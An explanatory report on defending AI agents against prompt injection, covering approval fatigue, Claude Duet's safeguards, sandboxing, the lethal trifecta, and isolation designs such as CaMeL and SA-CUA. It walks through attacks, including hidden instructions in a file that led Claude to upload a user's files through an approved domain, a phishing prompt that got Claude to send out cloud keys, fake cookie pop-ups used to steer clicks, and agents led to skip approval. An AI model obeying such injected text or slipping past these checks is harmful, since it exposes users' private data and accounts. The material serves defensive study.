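| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. Having a tester approve every action as well as using auto mode would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

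Anthropic used this result to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. Even so, greater care would have to make a very large difference to close the gap.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

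Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

People do read some requests. Users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests by August 2026, but they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work. A plan is easier to judge than a command, and users see it when they are already thinking about the task. Claude in Chrome has let users approve a plan in advance since November 2025, according to Anthropic. However, the user approves the plan before the agent has read anything. "Enter the invoice as a new bill" is a good plan whether the invoice is genuine or fake, and in the OS-BLIND tests the danger appeared only after the agent had started work.

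Approval also works only if the agent asks for it, and Jones and colleagues got agents to skip that step. OpenAI also tried to keep users involved by giving Atlas a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites and a mode in which the agent worked without the user's logins, according to Fortune (2025). Working without logins protects users more than watching does because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but it doesn't work for tasks that need an account.

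On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Its evidence for the change comes specifically from Claude Code. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Claude Duet

Anthropic combined several of these defences in Claude Duet, an agent that watches a user's connected accounts and does tasks while the user is away. The company opened a research preview on 21 October 2026, with a waitlist for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. Duet works on a cloud computer and uses its own browser for sites without a connector. It competes with OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse.

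Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* describes the safeguards:

- **Approval cards.** Duet asks before it makes a payment, deletes information or sends a message that may be sensitive. The card shows the action, the content and the recipients. It sits outside the model, so nothing that Duet reads can answer it.
- **A separate check.** Another automated system, also outside the model, judges whether each action matches what the user wanted.
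- **Forbidden actions.** Duet may not trade securities, move money between bank accounts or enter someone else's account, even if the user approves.
- **A filter on outgoing data.** A classifier looks for sensitive information in messages and browser uploads. Duet's instructions are never to share login details, full card numbers or government identity numbers. Health and financial details need the user's explicit consent.

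Tired users can accidentally approve an action that needs an approval card, but not one that is forbidden. The cards are still better than ordinary permission requests, because they show where something is going and appear only for certain actions. Anthropic still calls approval fatigue "a serious issue" and expects to keep adjusting how often Duet asks. If it asks too often, people will stop reading the cards, and if it asks too rarely, harmful actions will go ahead without the user being asked.

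Anthropic also warns that the filter may miss sensitive information or flag harmless messages. A user's instruction to send private details can count as consent, which could let the trick from the February phishing exercise work again. Page text and downloads still reach the model, so Duet depends on Claude's resistance to injection. Anthropic's staff and an outside security firm have tested the service, but tests of the cloud browser and the sign-in form were unfinished when Help Net Security described them. According to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*, Anthropic says Duet can also misjudge what is urgent.

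Suppose the bookkeeper gives Duet the supplier's invoice, and the grey line leads Duet to try to email recent statements to an outside address. She would probably get a card showing the address, and the filter might stop the message because it contains financial details. A changed bank account number could still get through, because she asked Duet to save the bill and doing so may not require a card.

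## How much does isolating the agent help?

Isolation limits what a harmful action can reach if training, filters and user approval fail to stop it. If the bookkeeper's agent works on a machine that holds one invoice and has no network connection, the grey line may still fool it, but there are no bank statements to steal and no way to send them. Isolation also limits the damage if the agent makes a mistake or the bookkeeper unknowingly pastes in a malicious request.

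Isolation is especially useful against an attacker who keeps trying. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and can do at most *L* damage (the blast radius), the expected loss from one attack is at most *p* × *L*. Better models and filters reduce *p*, but the chance of at least one success still rises with repeated attempts. Isolation limits *L*, which caps the loss however often the attacker tries. Anthropic says its safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows as its models become more capable and get more access. In April 2026 it held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too high.

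### What a sandbox is made of

Engineers usually combine several mechanisms:

- **Container.** Programs in a container have their own files and processes but normally share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine outside. A flaw in the kernel can let them out.
- **Virtual machine.** This is a software imitation of a whole computer, with its own kernel. A layer called the hypervisor separates it from the real machine. It is a stronger barrier than a container but takes longer to start.
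- **Mounted folder.** This is a real folder that programs inside the sandbox can open. Cowork can mount one for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deletion. The software has to follow any shortcut to its target before it checks whether access is allowed. Otherwise a shortcut in the Invoices folder could lead to Payroll.
- **Credentials kept outside.** A program outside the sandbox holds the passwords and access keys and makes requests on the agent's behalf. Code inside can't steal a key it never receives, though the agent can still misuse the service that the key opens.
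- **Egress control.** All outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a program that forwards only what its rules allow. The rules are usually a list of approved domains.

None of these relies on the model to recognise an attack.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains its three main agent products and where that had failed. The products have different users, so they have different boundaries:

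| | claude.ai, when it runs code | Claude Code | Claude Cowork, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Claude's code runs | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | A sandbox on the developer's machine | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| What it can reach | Files in that session | Files on the machine for reading, the project folder for writing, and no network by default | The folders the user connects, and approved domains |
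| What the user must understand | Nothing about the code | Shell commands, when Claude asks to go beyond the sandbox | Which folders to connect |

Connectors extend the reach of all three. The claude.ai container puts the least at risk, but it can't open the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions.

Claude Code needs the developer's files and tools. Its sandbox, which uses functions built into macOS and Linux, reduced permission requests by 84%. Because Claude Code can read files outside the project, the network block does much of the work of keeping them private. The remaining requests still need someone who can judge a command like this one, which deletes every temporary file in a folder and its subfolders:

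`find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`

Anthropic decided it couldn't expect this of office workers, so it gave Cowork a fixed boundary instead. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant an exception. This was very secure, but if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside.

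Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. However, its *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that in this version a permission system in the application, rather than the hypervisor, controls which files the agent loop can open. The file boundary therefore depends more on Anthropic's own code.

New Cowork tasks for individual subscribers have run on Anthropic's servers since 6 October 2026, and Anthropic gives these users no setting to change that. Each session gets a new sandbox that can't reach the customer's internal network. Its traffic goes through a proxy that code inside the sandbox can't reconfigure. The sandbox holds only credentials that expire within hours, and the keys for connectors never enter it.

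### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. But it used to read the folder's settings file before asking, and that file could contain a hook, a command that runs automatically. An attacker could put a hook in a shared code project, and it would run on the machine of anyone who opened the project in Claude Code, even just to review it.

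Anthropic received three reports of flaws like this between mid-2025 and January 2026. Ordinary start-up code ran the attacker's command, so the attacker didn't need to fool the model. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before processing a project's settings. The company now advises developers to treat a newly opened folder with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

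### A malicious request from the user

In the phishing exercise of February 2026, the attack came through the user, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud access keys in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same.

A file rule that kept Claude out of the folder with the keys would have prevented the theft, and so would an egress rule that blocked the upload. Neither rule requires anyone to decide whether the request was genuine.

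Anthropic's staff then nearly created a second problem by posting the working prompt for discussion on Slack, which some of the company's internal agents read. After someone pointed this out, the staff added a unique string of text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Files that left through an approved domain

The Cowork failure is the most instructive because the sandbox worked as designed. Cowork's proxy blocked most of the internet but had to allow Anthropic's own domain, since the product can't run without it. The attack went like this:

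1. The user put a file in a connected folder. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to Anthropic, using the attacker's key.
3. The proxy checked the destination, found it on the approved list, and let the upload through.
4. The files arrived in the attacker's account.

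The proxy checked which domain the data was going to but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants access to every function available through it. If the bookkeeper's company approves Gmail's domain so that her agent can read invoices, it also lets the agent email those invoices to anyone.

Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It accepts requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session's own token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other customers' requests.

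The security company PromptArmor published this attack within days of Cowork's release in January 2026. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*, the same flaw had been reported in Claude Code the previous October, and PromptArmor said that Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it. Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Cowork's non-technical customers couldn't be expected to recognise such actions, which seems right.

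Other companies have made similar mistakes. Willison describes one at Salesforce in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection on his blog. One of the approved domains had expired, and researchers bought it and used it to collect customer data from Salesforce's agent.

A narrower rule can also let data leak. Claude's tool for opening web pages was supposed to visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't get Claude to put private data into a new address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that Claude's choice of links could reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow those links.

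Cowork's egress rules don't cover all traffic. According to Anthropic, an organisation's network settings don't apply to Claude's web search, its page-opening tool, connectors or Claude in Chrome. Data can leave through any of these even if an administrator has approved only two domains, so each needs its own restrictions.

Anthropic says the well-tested parts of its sandboxes, such as the hypervisor, held up in all these cases, while the parts it built itself failed. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the security company Armadin had found a way to escape Cowork's isolation on Windows and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic said this didn't qualify as a security issue because an attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer.

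### The cost of isolation

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors office computers for signs of a break-in. The virtual machine that isolates Claude in Cowork also prevents this software from monitoring what happens inside it. If an injected instruction made Claude misuse files there, the security team might see only that a virtual machine was running.

Anthropic first addressed this with event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards. It now has a beta feature that lets a company run its EDR sensor inside the virtual machine on Macs and Windows computers. The feature doesn't cover sessions on Anthropic's servers. For those, a company depends on the records Anthropic supplies, which include tool calls, file access and approvals.

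Isolation also makes the agent less useful. Without the desktop app, Cowork can't open local files, use connectors installed on the computer, control Chrome or operate the screen, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork AI agent is now available on mobile and web*. It could still write a report from uploaded documents, but it couldn't enter a bill in the bookkeeper's old accounting program. Customers who want that work done have good reason to give the agent more access.

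### The user's desktop and a separate machine

These sandboxes offer very little protection when an agent controls the bookkeeper's real desktop. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* describes the computer-use tools as operating on the host, the real computer outside the virtual machine. Blocking some applications and closing sensitive files still reduces the damage the agent could do. But the agent can use any function in the applications left open to it, and screen control bypasses Cowork's folder limits.

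A safer option is to give the agent a desktop of its own. The company could install the accounting program on a spare computer or virtual machine, with:

- a separate login that can draft bills but not approve payments;
- a folder for incoming invoices and no other company files;
- no email, chat or saved passwords;
- a network rule that allows only the accounting service.

The grey line could then spoil some drafts or expose records that the login can open, but it couldn't get into the bookkeeper's mailbox or bank account. This setup is close to what Anthropic advised developers to use in 2025, before it offered computer use on customers' own desktops. However, somebody has to create the login, deliver the invoices and maintain the machine.

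A cloud machine saves some of that work because the provider maintains it and can delete it after each task. It also keeps the agent's code off the office network. However, the company's documents go to the provider's servers, and the agent can't use programs installed only on the office computer. Cowork can reach those programs through its desktop app, but if computer use is switched on, the agent can again reach her real desktop.

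Separate accounts matter more than separate hardware. If the bookkeeper signs in to her own Gmail on a cloud machine, the agent can still read and send her mail. Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome worked through the victim's signed-in Gmail, so moving the browser to another computer wouldn't have stopped it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions it is authorised to take there.

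### The lethal trifecta

Since most useful agents need some access, people have proposed rules about which permissions are dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, and the agent must be able to read the private data and send it out.

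Willison advises removing at least one of three things from an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, or the ability to send data out. He thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove without making the agent much less useful. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker will look for the other 5%.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, works this way. It limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but an injection can still make ChatGPT's answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was for people at elevated risk, not everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison approves of the design but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

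Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested in August that auto mode was "defeating the lethal trifecta" without removing the permissions. In the Trajectory Labs test, none of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three Claude models in Claude Code with auto mode on. This is a strong result for coding, but even if the 72 scenarios were representative, the true success rate could be as high as about 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package that a project presents as a normal set-up step.

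### The Agents Rule of Two

Data theft isn't the only danger, since an injected agent can also delete files or make payments. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these as well. Meta adapted the idea from a 2019 rule for writing code in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

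- it can process untrusted content;
- it can access private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant may read the web and access the customer's private details, but a person must confirm every booking. A research agent may read the web and fill in forms, but its browser has none of the user's logins. A coding agent may change a company's internal systems but reads only material from trusted authors.

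An agent can sometimes switch between pairs during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then open internal systems, provided that it permanently loses outside communication from that point. Otherwise, an instruction it picked up on the web could still cause a leak later.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule for covering more than data theft, but pointed out that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. For example, a research agent with no logins could still post spam through web forms. In its guidance for Cowork, Anthropic also treats the combination of untrusted content and harmful actions as enough for an attack. Meta itself warns that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes and doesn't replace least privilege.

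Applied to the bookkeeper's invoice, the rule gives these results:

| Where the agent works | Untrusted content | Private data or sensitive systems | Can change things or send data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with only the invoice and no network | Yes | Only the invoice | Only files in the sandbox |
| Separate machine with a draft-only login | Yes | What that login can open | Drafts in the accounting program |
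| Cloud machine signed in to her accounts | Yes | Her mail and company systems | Yes, through those accounts |
| Her own logged-in desktop | Yes | Whatever is open or signed in | Yes, through any approved program |

Her own desktop has all three properties even if nobody makes a mistake or chooses a risky setting. The supplier's invoice is untrusted content, her open sessions give access to private data, and the agent has to click and type to do the job. Blocking most of the internet wouldn't stop data from leaving, because a mail program can send it to anyone through a domain the company has approved.

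Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person or another reliable check supervises it. The evidence that human supervision works is poor, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. For the invoice task, private access is the easiest property to reduce, by taking the agent off her desktop and giving it its own login. If the agent only operated an internal dashboard, the company could instead keep untrusted content away from it, but would have to make sure no outside email or chat message appeared on the same screen.

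## Can an agent be designed so that untrusted content cannot steer it?

Several research groups have built working prototypes of agents in which the model that chooses the actions never receives untrusted content, such as the grey line in the bookkeeper's invoice. This design is stricter than filters or isolation, but the prototypes that operate a screen finish much less ordinary work than agents without this restriction.

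### Biba's rule

Military computer security in the 1970s was mostly about keeping secrets from leaking. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Ken Biba wrote for the US Air Force, instead addressed bad data getting in and changing what a program does. A program has integrity, in Biba's sense, if people can rely on it to keep behaving as its creator intended. An attacker can break that directly, by overwriting the program's files, or indirectly, by giving it malicious data. Biba compared the direct attack to an assault with a knife and the indirect one to poisoning someone's food. To stop an indirect attack, a system has to know where each piece of information came from and what route it took.

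The best-known rule from this work forbids a program to read anything less trustworthy than itself. If *il*(*x*) is the integrity level of *x*, a program *s* may read a file *f* only if

*il*(*s*) ≤ *il*(*f*).

Under the opposite rule, which protects secrets, a user may read a file only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification.

An agent with the bookkeeper's authority breaks Biba's rule when it reads a stranger's invoice. One way to avoid this is to divide the work between two models.

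### One model to act and one to read

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model, which plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted content, and a quarantined model, which reads that content but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes material between them. If the bookkeeper asks for a summary of her latest email, the process goes like this:

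1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores the text as `$VAR1`, and gives the model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller sends the real text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

If the email contains an order to delete her inbox, the quarantined model may well produce a bad summary, but it cannot delete anything. The privileged model can safely receive the quarantined model's answer only if the controller can check it, for example when the answer must be one of a fixed set of categories.

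Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also trusts whatever the user types, so it would not have stopped the malicious request that an Anthropic employee pasted into Claude Code.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind later pointed out another flaw. Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for. His address is in the meeting notes." The privileged model plans the steps correctly, and the quarantined model reads Bob's address from the notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model returns the attacker's address, and the agent sends the document there without deviating from the plan.

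Researchers call the sequence of steps the control flow and the values that pass through those steps the data flow. Separating the two models protects the control flow but not the data flow.

### How CaMeL tracks where values come from

DeepMind's remedy is a system called CaMeL. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder becomes roughly this:

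```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, text="Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

A special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. The email came from outside, so the interpreter tags it as untrusted. The address came from the email, so it inherits the tag. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks the call without consulting a model. It applies a policy written in advance, such as "send only to known addresses, and otherwise ask the user".

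CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they describe a piece of data, whereas Hardy's capabilities granted access to a file. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the pair of models protects against attacks on the control flow, and the capabilities protect against attacks on the data flow. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the injections in the AgentDojo benchmark, with comparable task performance.

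Somebody still has to write the policies and keep them up to date. An unknown address also sends the question back to the user, which brings back approval fatigue. There is a subtler leak as well:

```
if ask_quarantined_model("Is this bill overdue?", email) == "yes":
    pay(usual_supplier)
```

The supplier is a trusted value, so a policy that checks only the tag on `usual_supplier` would allow the payment, even though a stranger's email determined whether it happened. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags that follow only the data are not enough for some plans. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap by also tagging whatever depends on an untrusted condition.

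CaMeL relies on data that arrives with labels. A tool such as `get_last_email` can supply them because it returns one email from one known source. A screenshot has no labels, and a click's coordinates don't contain enough information for a policy to allow or block it. The privileged model also apparently has to read the screen to choose its next action, which Biba's rule forbids.

### Planning before looking

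Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, got round the last problem by having the privileged model write the whole plan before anything looks at the screen. The plan has to cover whatever might turn up. For the end of the bookkeeper's task, part of it might look like this:

```
if screen_shows("a warning that this invoice already exists"):
    stop()
else:
    click(find("Save button"))
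```

When the plan runs, the quarantined model looks at the screenshot and supplies the coordinates of the button. A separate call compares the model's description of the screen with the condition and returns true or false. Because neither can add a step to the plan, and no branch of the plan sends bank statements, the agent won't send any even if the grey line contains a request for them.

Plans of this kind averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of the plan is fallback steps that never run.

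The paper's main claim is that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld. The figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, and a task counts as solved if any of five plans worked. With one plan per task, the agent solved 28%. Relying on the five-plan figure assumes there is a way to identify the plan that worked. The figure is also less useful for a live desktop, where a failed first attempt may already have saved a wrong bill.

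The paper also reports a gain for a small open model, UI-TARS, from 24.4% to 29.0% of all tasks, in a comparison that allowed up to three plans. On the first plan alone, the protected agent solved 15.0% of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically, while the unprotected model appears to have solved about 18%.

The protected agent used only 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected one. Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time with the untrusted results blanked out. It achieved similar results but used 29.6 times the tokens, because it sent the full history to the planner at every step.

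An attacker can still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most web plans include a step that closes cookie pop-ups, so they made an advertisement that looked like a cookie pop-up. The quarantined model returned the advertisement's position, the agent clicked it, and the browser opened the attacker's site. The agent followed its original plan throughout.

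They tried two defences. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code. It worked against simple banners, because the code labelled them as advertisements, but not against banners that could change that label. The other used a second model as a check, but that model couldn't reliably catch fake cookie pop-ups without also blocking too many real ones. Advertisements with carefully altered pixels got past both defences. The guarantee therefore covers which actions the plan can contain, but not where a click lands.

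### Masking the untrusted parts of a web page

An agent that could see the trustworthy parts of a page wouldn't have to plan its actions without looking at the page. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this using the Document Object Model (DOM), the structured description from which a browser draws a page. The site's owner marks each part that outsiders can fill, such as reviews and comments. Software replaces those parts with placeholders such as "merchant-name:3" before the agent receives a screenshot. The agent can then work step by step while seeing the menus and buttons.

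If it needs information hidden by a placeholder, it queries a quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or a choice from at most ten options. An instruction such as "Email the statements to this address" fits none of these forms.

In a test of 100 tasks on ten purpose-built websites, half of the tasks needed masked content. The agents did about as well with protection as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to process. On GitLab, a real system for managing software projects, a few kinds of task failed because the answer was free text, such as a contributor's name. The agents could complete these tasks when a user could approve the text first, so the approval problem remains for tasks of this kind.

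The researchers also planted injections on GitLab, strengthening the attacks from a benchmark called WASP because recent models no longer fell for the originals. They tested Claude Sonnet 4:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| A warning in the agent's instructions | 8% |
| Masking | 0% |
| Masking, with one attacked field wrongly labelled as trusted | 6% |

The last row matters most in practice. One wrong label turned a guarantee into something about as good as a written warning.

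The labels depend on site owners being honest and willing to create them. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules per site when they labelled three sites by hand, but *Secure-CUA* (2026), a similar design from October, used 66 entries for GitLab alone. A language model can also propose the labels after software has removed the text from the page. In the masking team's test, the model found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab.

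Even correct labels don't protect the data flow. Suppose a user writes, "Invite Marko to my dotfiles project as a guest." The project names are masked, so the agent goes down the list and asks the quarantined model whether each project is called dotfiles. If an attacker's project comes first and its name tricks the model into answering yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project. The researchers found this case by giving a simulated attacker complete control over the model's answers.

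None of this helps with the bookkeeper's old accounting program, which is not a web page and has no DOM.

### Hiding the screen by default

In October, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) published *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, which describes a design called SA-CUA that also covers desktop programs. It uses the accessibility tree, the text description of windows, buttons and fields that an operating system supplies to screen readers. SA-CUA starts by blacking out the contents of every page and document, then reveals only what a rule identifies as trustworthy. The tree is often incomplete, but a missing entry in SA-CUA leaves the agent unable to see something harmless, whereas in a system that masks only known dangers it could let an attack through.

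A part of the screen counts as untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. For example, the word "created" above a forum post is trusted, but the time next to it is untrusted because the post's author chose when to post.

A language model proposes the rules for each site or program. It receives the tree with the text removed, so that a page can't influence it. For example, it might propose revealing everything in the bar at the top of a forum. A final check reads the text but can only delete rules, so an injection at that step could at most black out more of the screen.

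The privileged model receives the censored screenshot. A quarantined model receives the whole screen and answers questions from the privileged model, which gets the answers as named variables with their contents hidden, as in Willison's design. SA-CUA also blocks any click in a blacked-out area and any typing while a blacked-out field is selected.

### How SA-CUA accepts a value from a forum post

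The design described so far is very secure but not very useful, because many tasks depend on a fact that only an outsider has supplied. SA-CUA lets such a fact through by a process called endorsement, which compares the fact with an expectation formed without seeing it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to install a Python package that a forum post recommends for printing coloured text in the terminal. The post names `termcolor`.

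1. The privileged model asks the quarantined model for the package name in the post. It receives a variable and cannot read the name.
2. A model that has seen neither the post nor the name answers a question based on the user's request: which Python package prints coloured text in a terminal?
3. Ordinary code compares the two names.
4. If they match, SA-CUA marks the name as trusted and shows it to the privileged model, which can now install the package.
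5. If they don't match, the name stays hidden and the agent has to find another way to check it or give up.

With the comparison, an attacker can make the check fail but can't get a name of their own choosing accepted. Asking a second model whether the name is right would be simpler, but the attacker could include an argument for accepting the name in the name itself. Checking that the package exists wouldn't be enough either, because anyone can register a name in Python's public package index.

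In the strictest version, the post serves very little purpose because a model already knows the answer. SA-CUA also lets the privileged model list a few acceptable names and use the post to choose between them, or look the answer up again on an approved website. It checks email senders against the user's contacts. In every case, the outsider's information can only confirm or select something that a trusted source could also supply.

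SA-CUA checks each part of a command in a similar way. In one test, a comment contained instructions to switch off the printing service before downloading some software. SA-CUA accepted the download because an independent search found the same software, but refused to switch off the printing service because the task didn't require it.

If a user asks the agent to "follow the instructions on screen", the request gives it nothing to check against. SA-CUA sends such requests back to the user and asks for more detail.

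### What SA-CUA achieved

Seip and colleagues tested the design with two models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They adapted 42 tasks from WASP, which the agent can do without reading the injection, and 65 from RedTeamCUA, in which the injection claims that a harmful step has to come first. They wrote another 78 in which the attacker swaps a value, such as a colleague's email address for a similar one. Two sets of ordinary tasks contained no attacks. The first figure in each cell is for Qwen and the second for Luna:

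| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Completed, CaMeL for computer use | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted WASP (42) | 4.8% / 7.1% | 81.7% / 97.6% | 61.1% / 73.8% | 88.9% / 100% |
| Adapted RedTeamCUA (65) | 46.2% / 38.5% | 95.4% / 98.5% | 18.5% / 27.7% | 86.2% / 81.5% |
| Swapped values (78) | 43.6% / 38.5% | 53.4% / 60.3% | 18.8% / 29.5% | 50.9% / 69.2% |
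| Ordinary OSWorld tasks (36) | No attacks | 58.3% / 58.3% | 8.3% / 8.3% | 30.6% / 38.9% |
| Ordinary tasks from the masking study (99) | No attacks | 90.9% / 91.9% | 9.1% / 19.2% | 50.5% / 49.5% |

No attack succeeded against SA-CUA or against CaMeL for computer use. The attack rates for Qwen count a task if any of three runs failed, while those for Luna come from one run.

No attack succeeded in the 65 RedTeamCUA tasks, but this is limited evidence that the design is secure. If the tasks were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 4.5%. The attackers also couldn't see the user's request, and the study reports no attacks developed specifically against SA-CUA. The case for the design depends more on its structure than on this result, and therefore on whether the labels are correct.

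To check SA-CUA's labels, the researchers labelled 160 screens from 18 web domains and 13 desktop programs by hand. SA-CUA hid all of the roughly 6,500 untrusted items that could contain free text. When the researchers applied the automatic version of untrusted content masking to the web pages, it left 37% to 44% of such items visible. The masking team reported a far better result, but the two groups counted errors differently and SA-CUA defines untrusted content more broadly.

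SA-CUA also hides between 56% and 77% of the trusted items. That must be part of why it does worse on ordinary work, along with the fact that some tasks depend on information it can't verify. On the 36 OSWorld tasks, the unprotected agents completed 21, and SA-CUA completed 11 with one model and 14 with the other.

One of SA-CUA's shortcuts also fits poorly with the rest of its design. It reveals short values that match certain patterns, such as prices, dates and reference numbers, because they have no room for an instruction. But an attacker can still falsify these values, and a thief would want to change some of them on an invoice. Seip and colleagues themselves argue that a single bit from an attacker can be enough to steer an agent.

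Most of the protection in these tests came from hiding the text. When the researchers removed endorsement and the limits on clicking, and let the privileged model read the typed answers, attacks succeeded on only 1.5% of the RedTeamCUA tasks and 3.8% of the swapped-value tasks. The agent completed 98.5% of the RedTeamCUA tasks, up from 80.0%, but completed fewer tasks in the other sets. These results come from one run with Qwen, and an attacker who knew about the change would probably have done better. Still, a developer might reasonably keep hiding the text and reserve strict endorsement for payments, passwords and outgoing messages.

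SA-CUA's privileged model used 7.5 times the tokens of the unprotected agent on tasks that succeeded. About 73% of those tokens were fixed instructions explaining the unusual tools. Providers charge less for instructions that are stored and reused, which brings the overhead down to 4.2 times. Training a model for the job might lower it further.

### A check against Claude

The researchers also gave ten of their harder attacks to current Claude models through Anthropic's own computer-use interface, with its default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack and completed all ten tasks. Two of the attacks hijacked Claude Sonnet 5. In both, a phishing email came from an address that resembled a colleague's, and Sonnet sent the sales report to the impostor. It completed the other eight tasks.

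On this small sample, Opus 5 with its ordinary safeguards was as secure as SA-CUA was in its own tests, and it completed every task. This is a serious argument for relying on better models, but zero successful attacks in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and nobody had tuned these attacks against Opus 5. Opus 4.5 also scored zero until Gray Swan's attacker improved. SA-CUA's protection doesn't depend on the privileged model recognising an attack, so it should weaken less when attackers learn what works against a particular model.

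Sonnet's two failures involved plausible addresses in place of the right ones. SA-CUA compares a sender with the user's contacts character by character, which software does reliably.

### What the guarantee leaves out

SA-CUA protects integrity but not confidentiality. It keeps outsiders from choosing the agent's actions, but the agent could still put private information into a public Reddit post while doing what the user asked. Protecting confidentiality requires a second set of labels that records who may receive each piece of information. According to *SPA* (2026), FIDES keeps both kinds of label for everything its planner has seen. A system with only integrity labels might not stop the OS-BLIND agents from forwarding a document full of login details, because the request came from the user.

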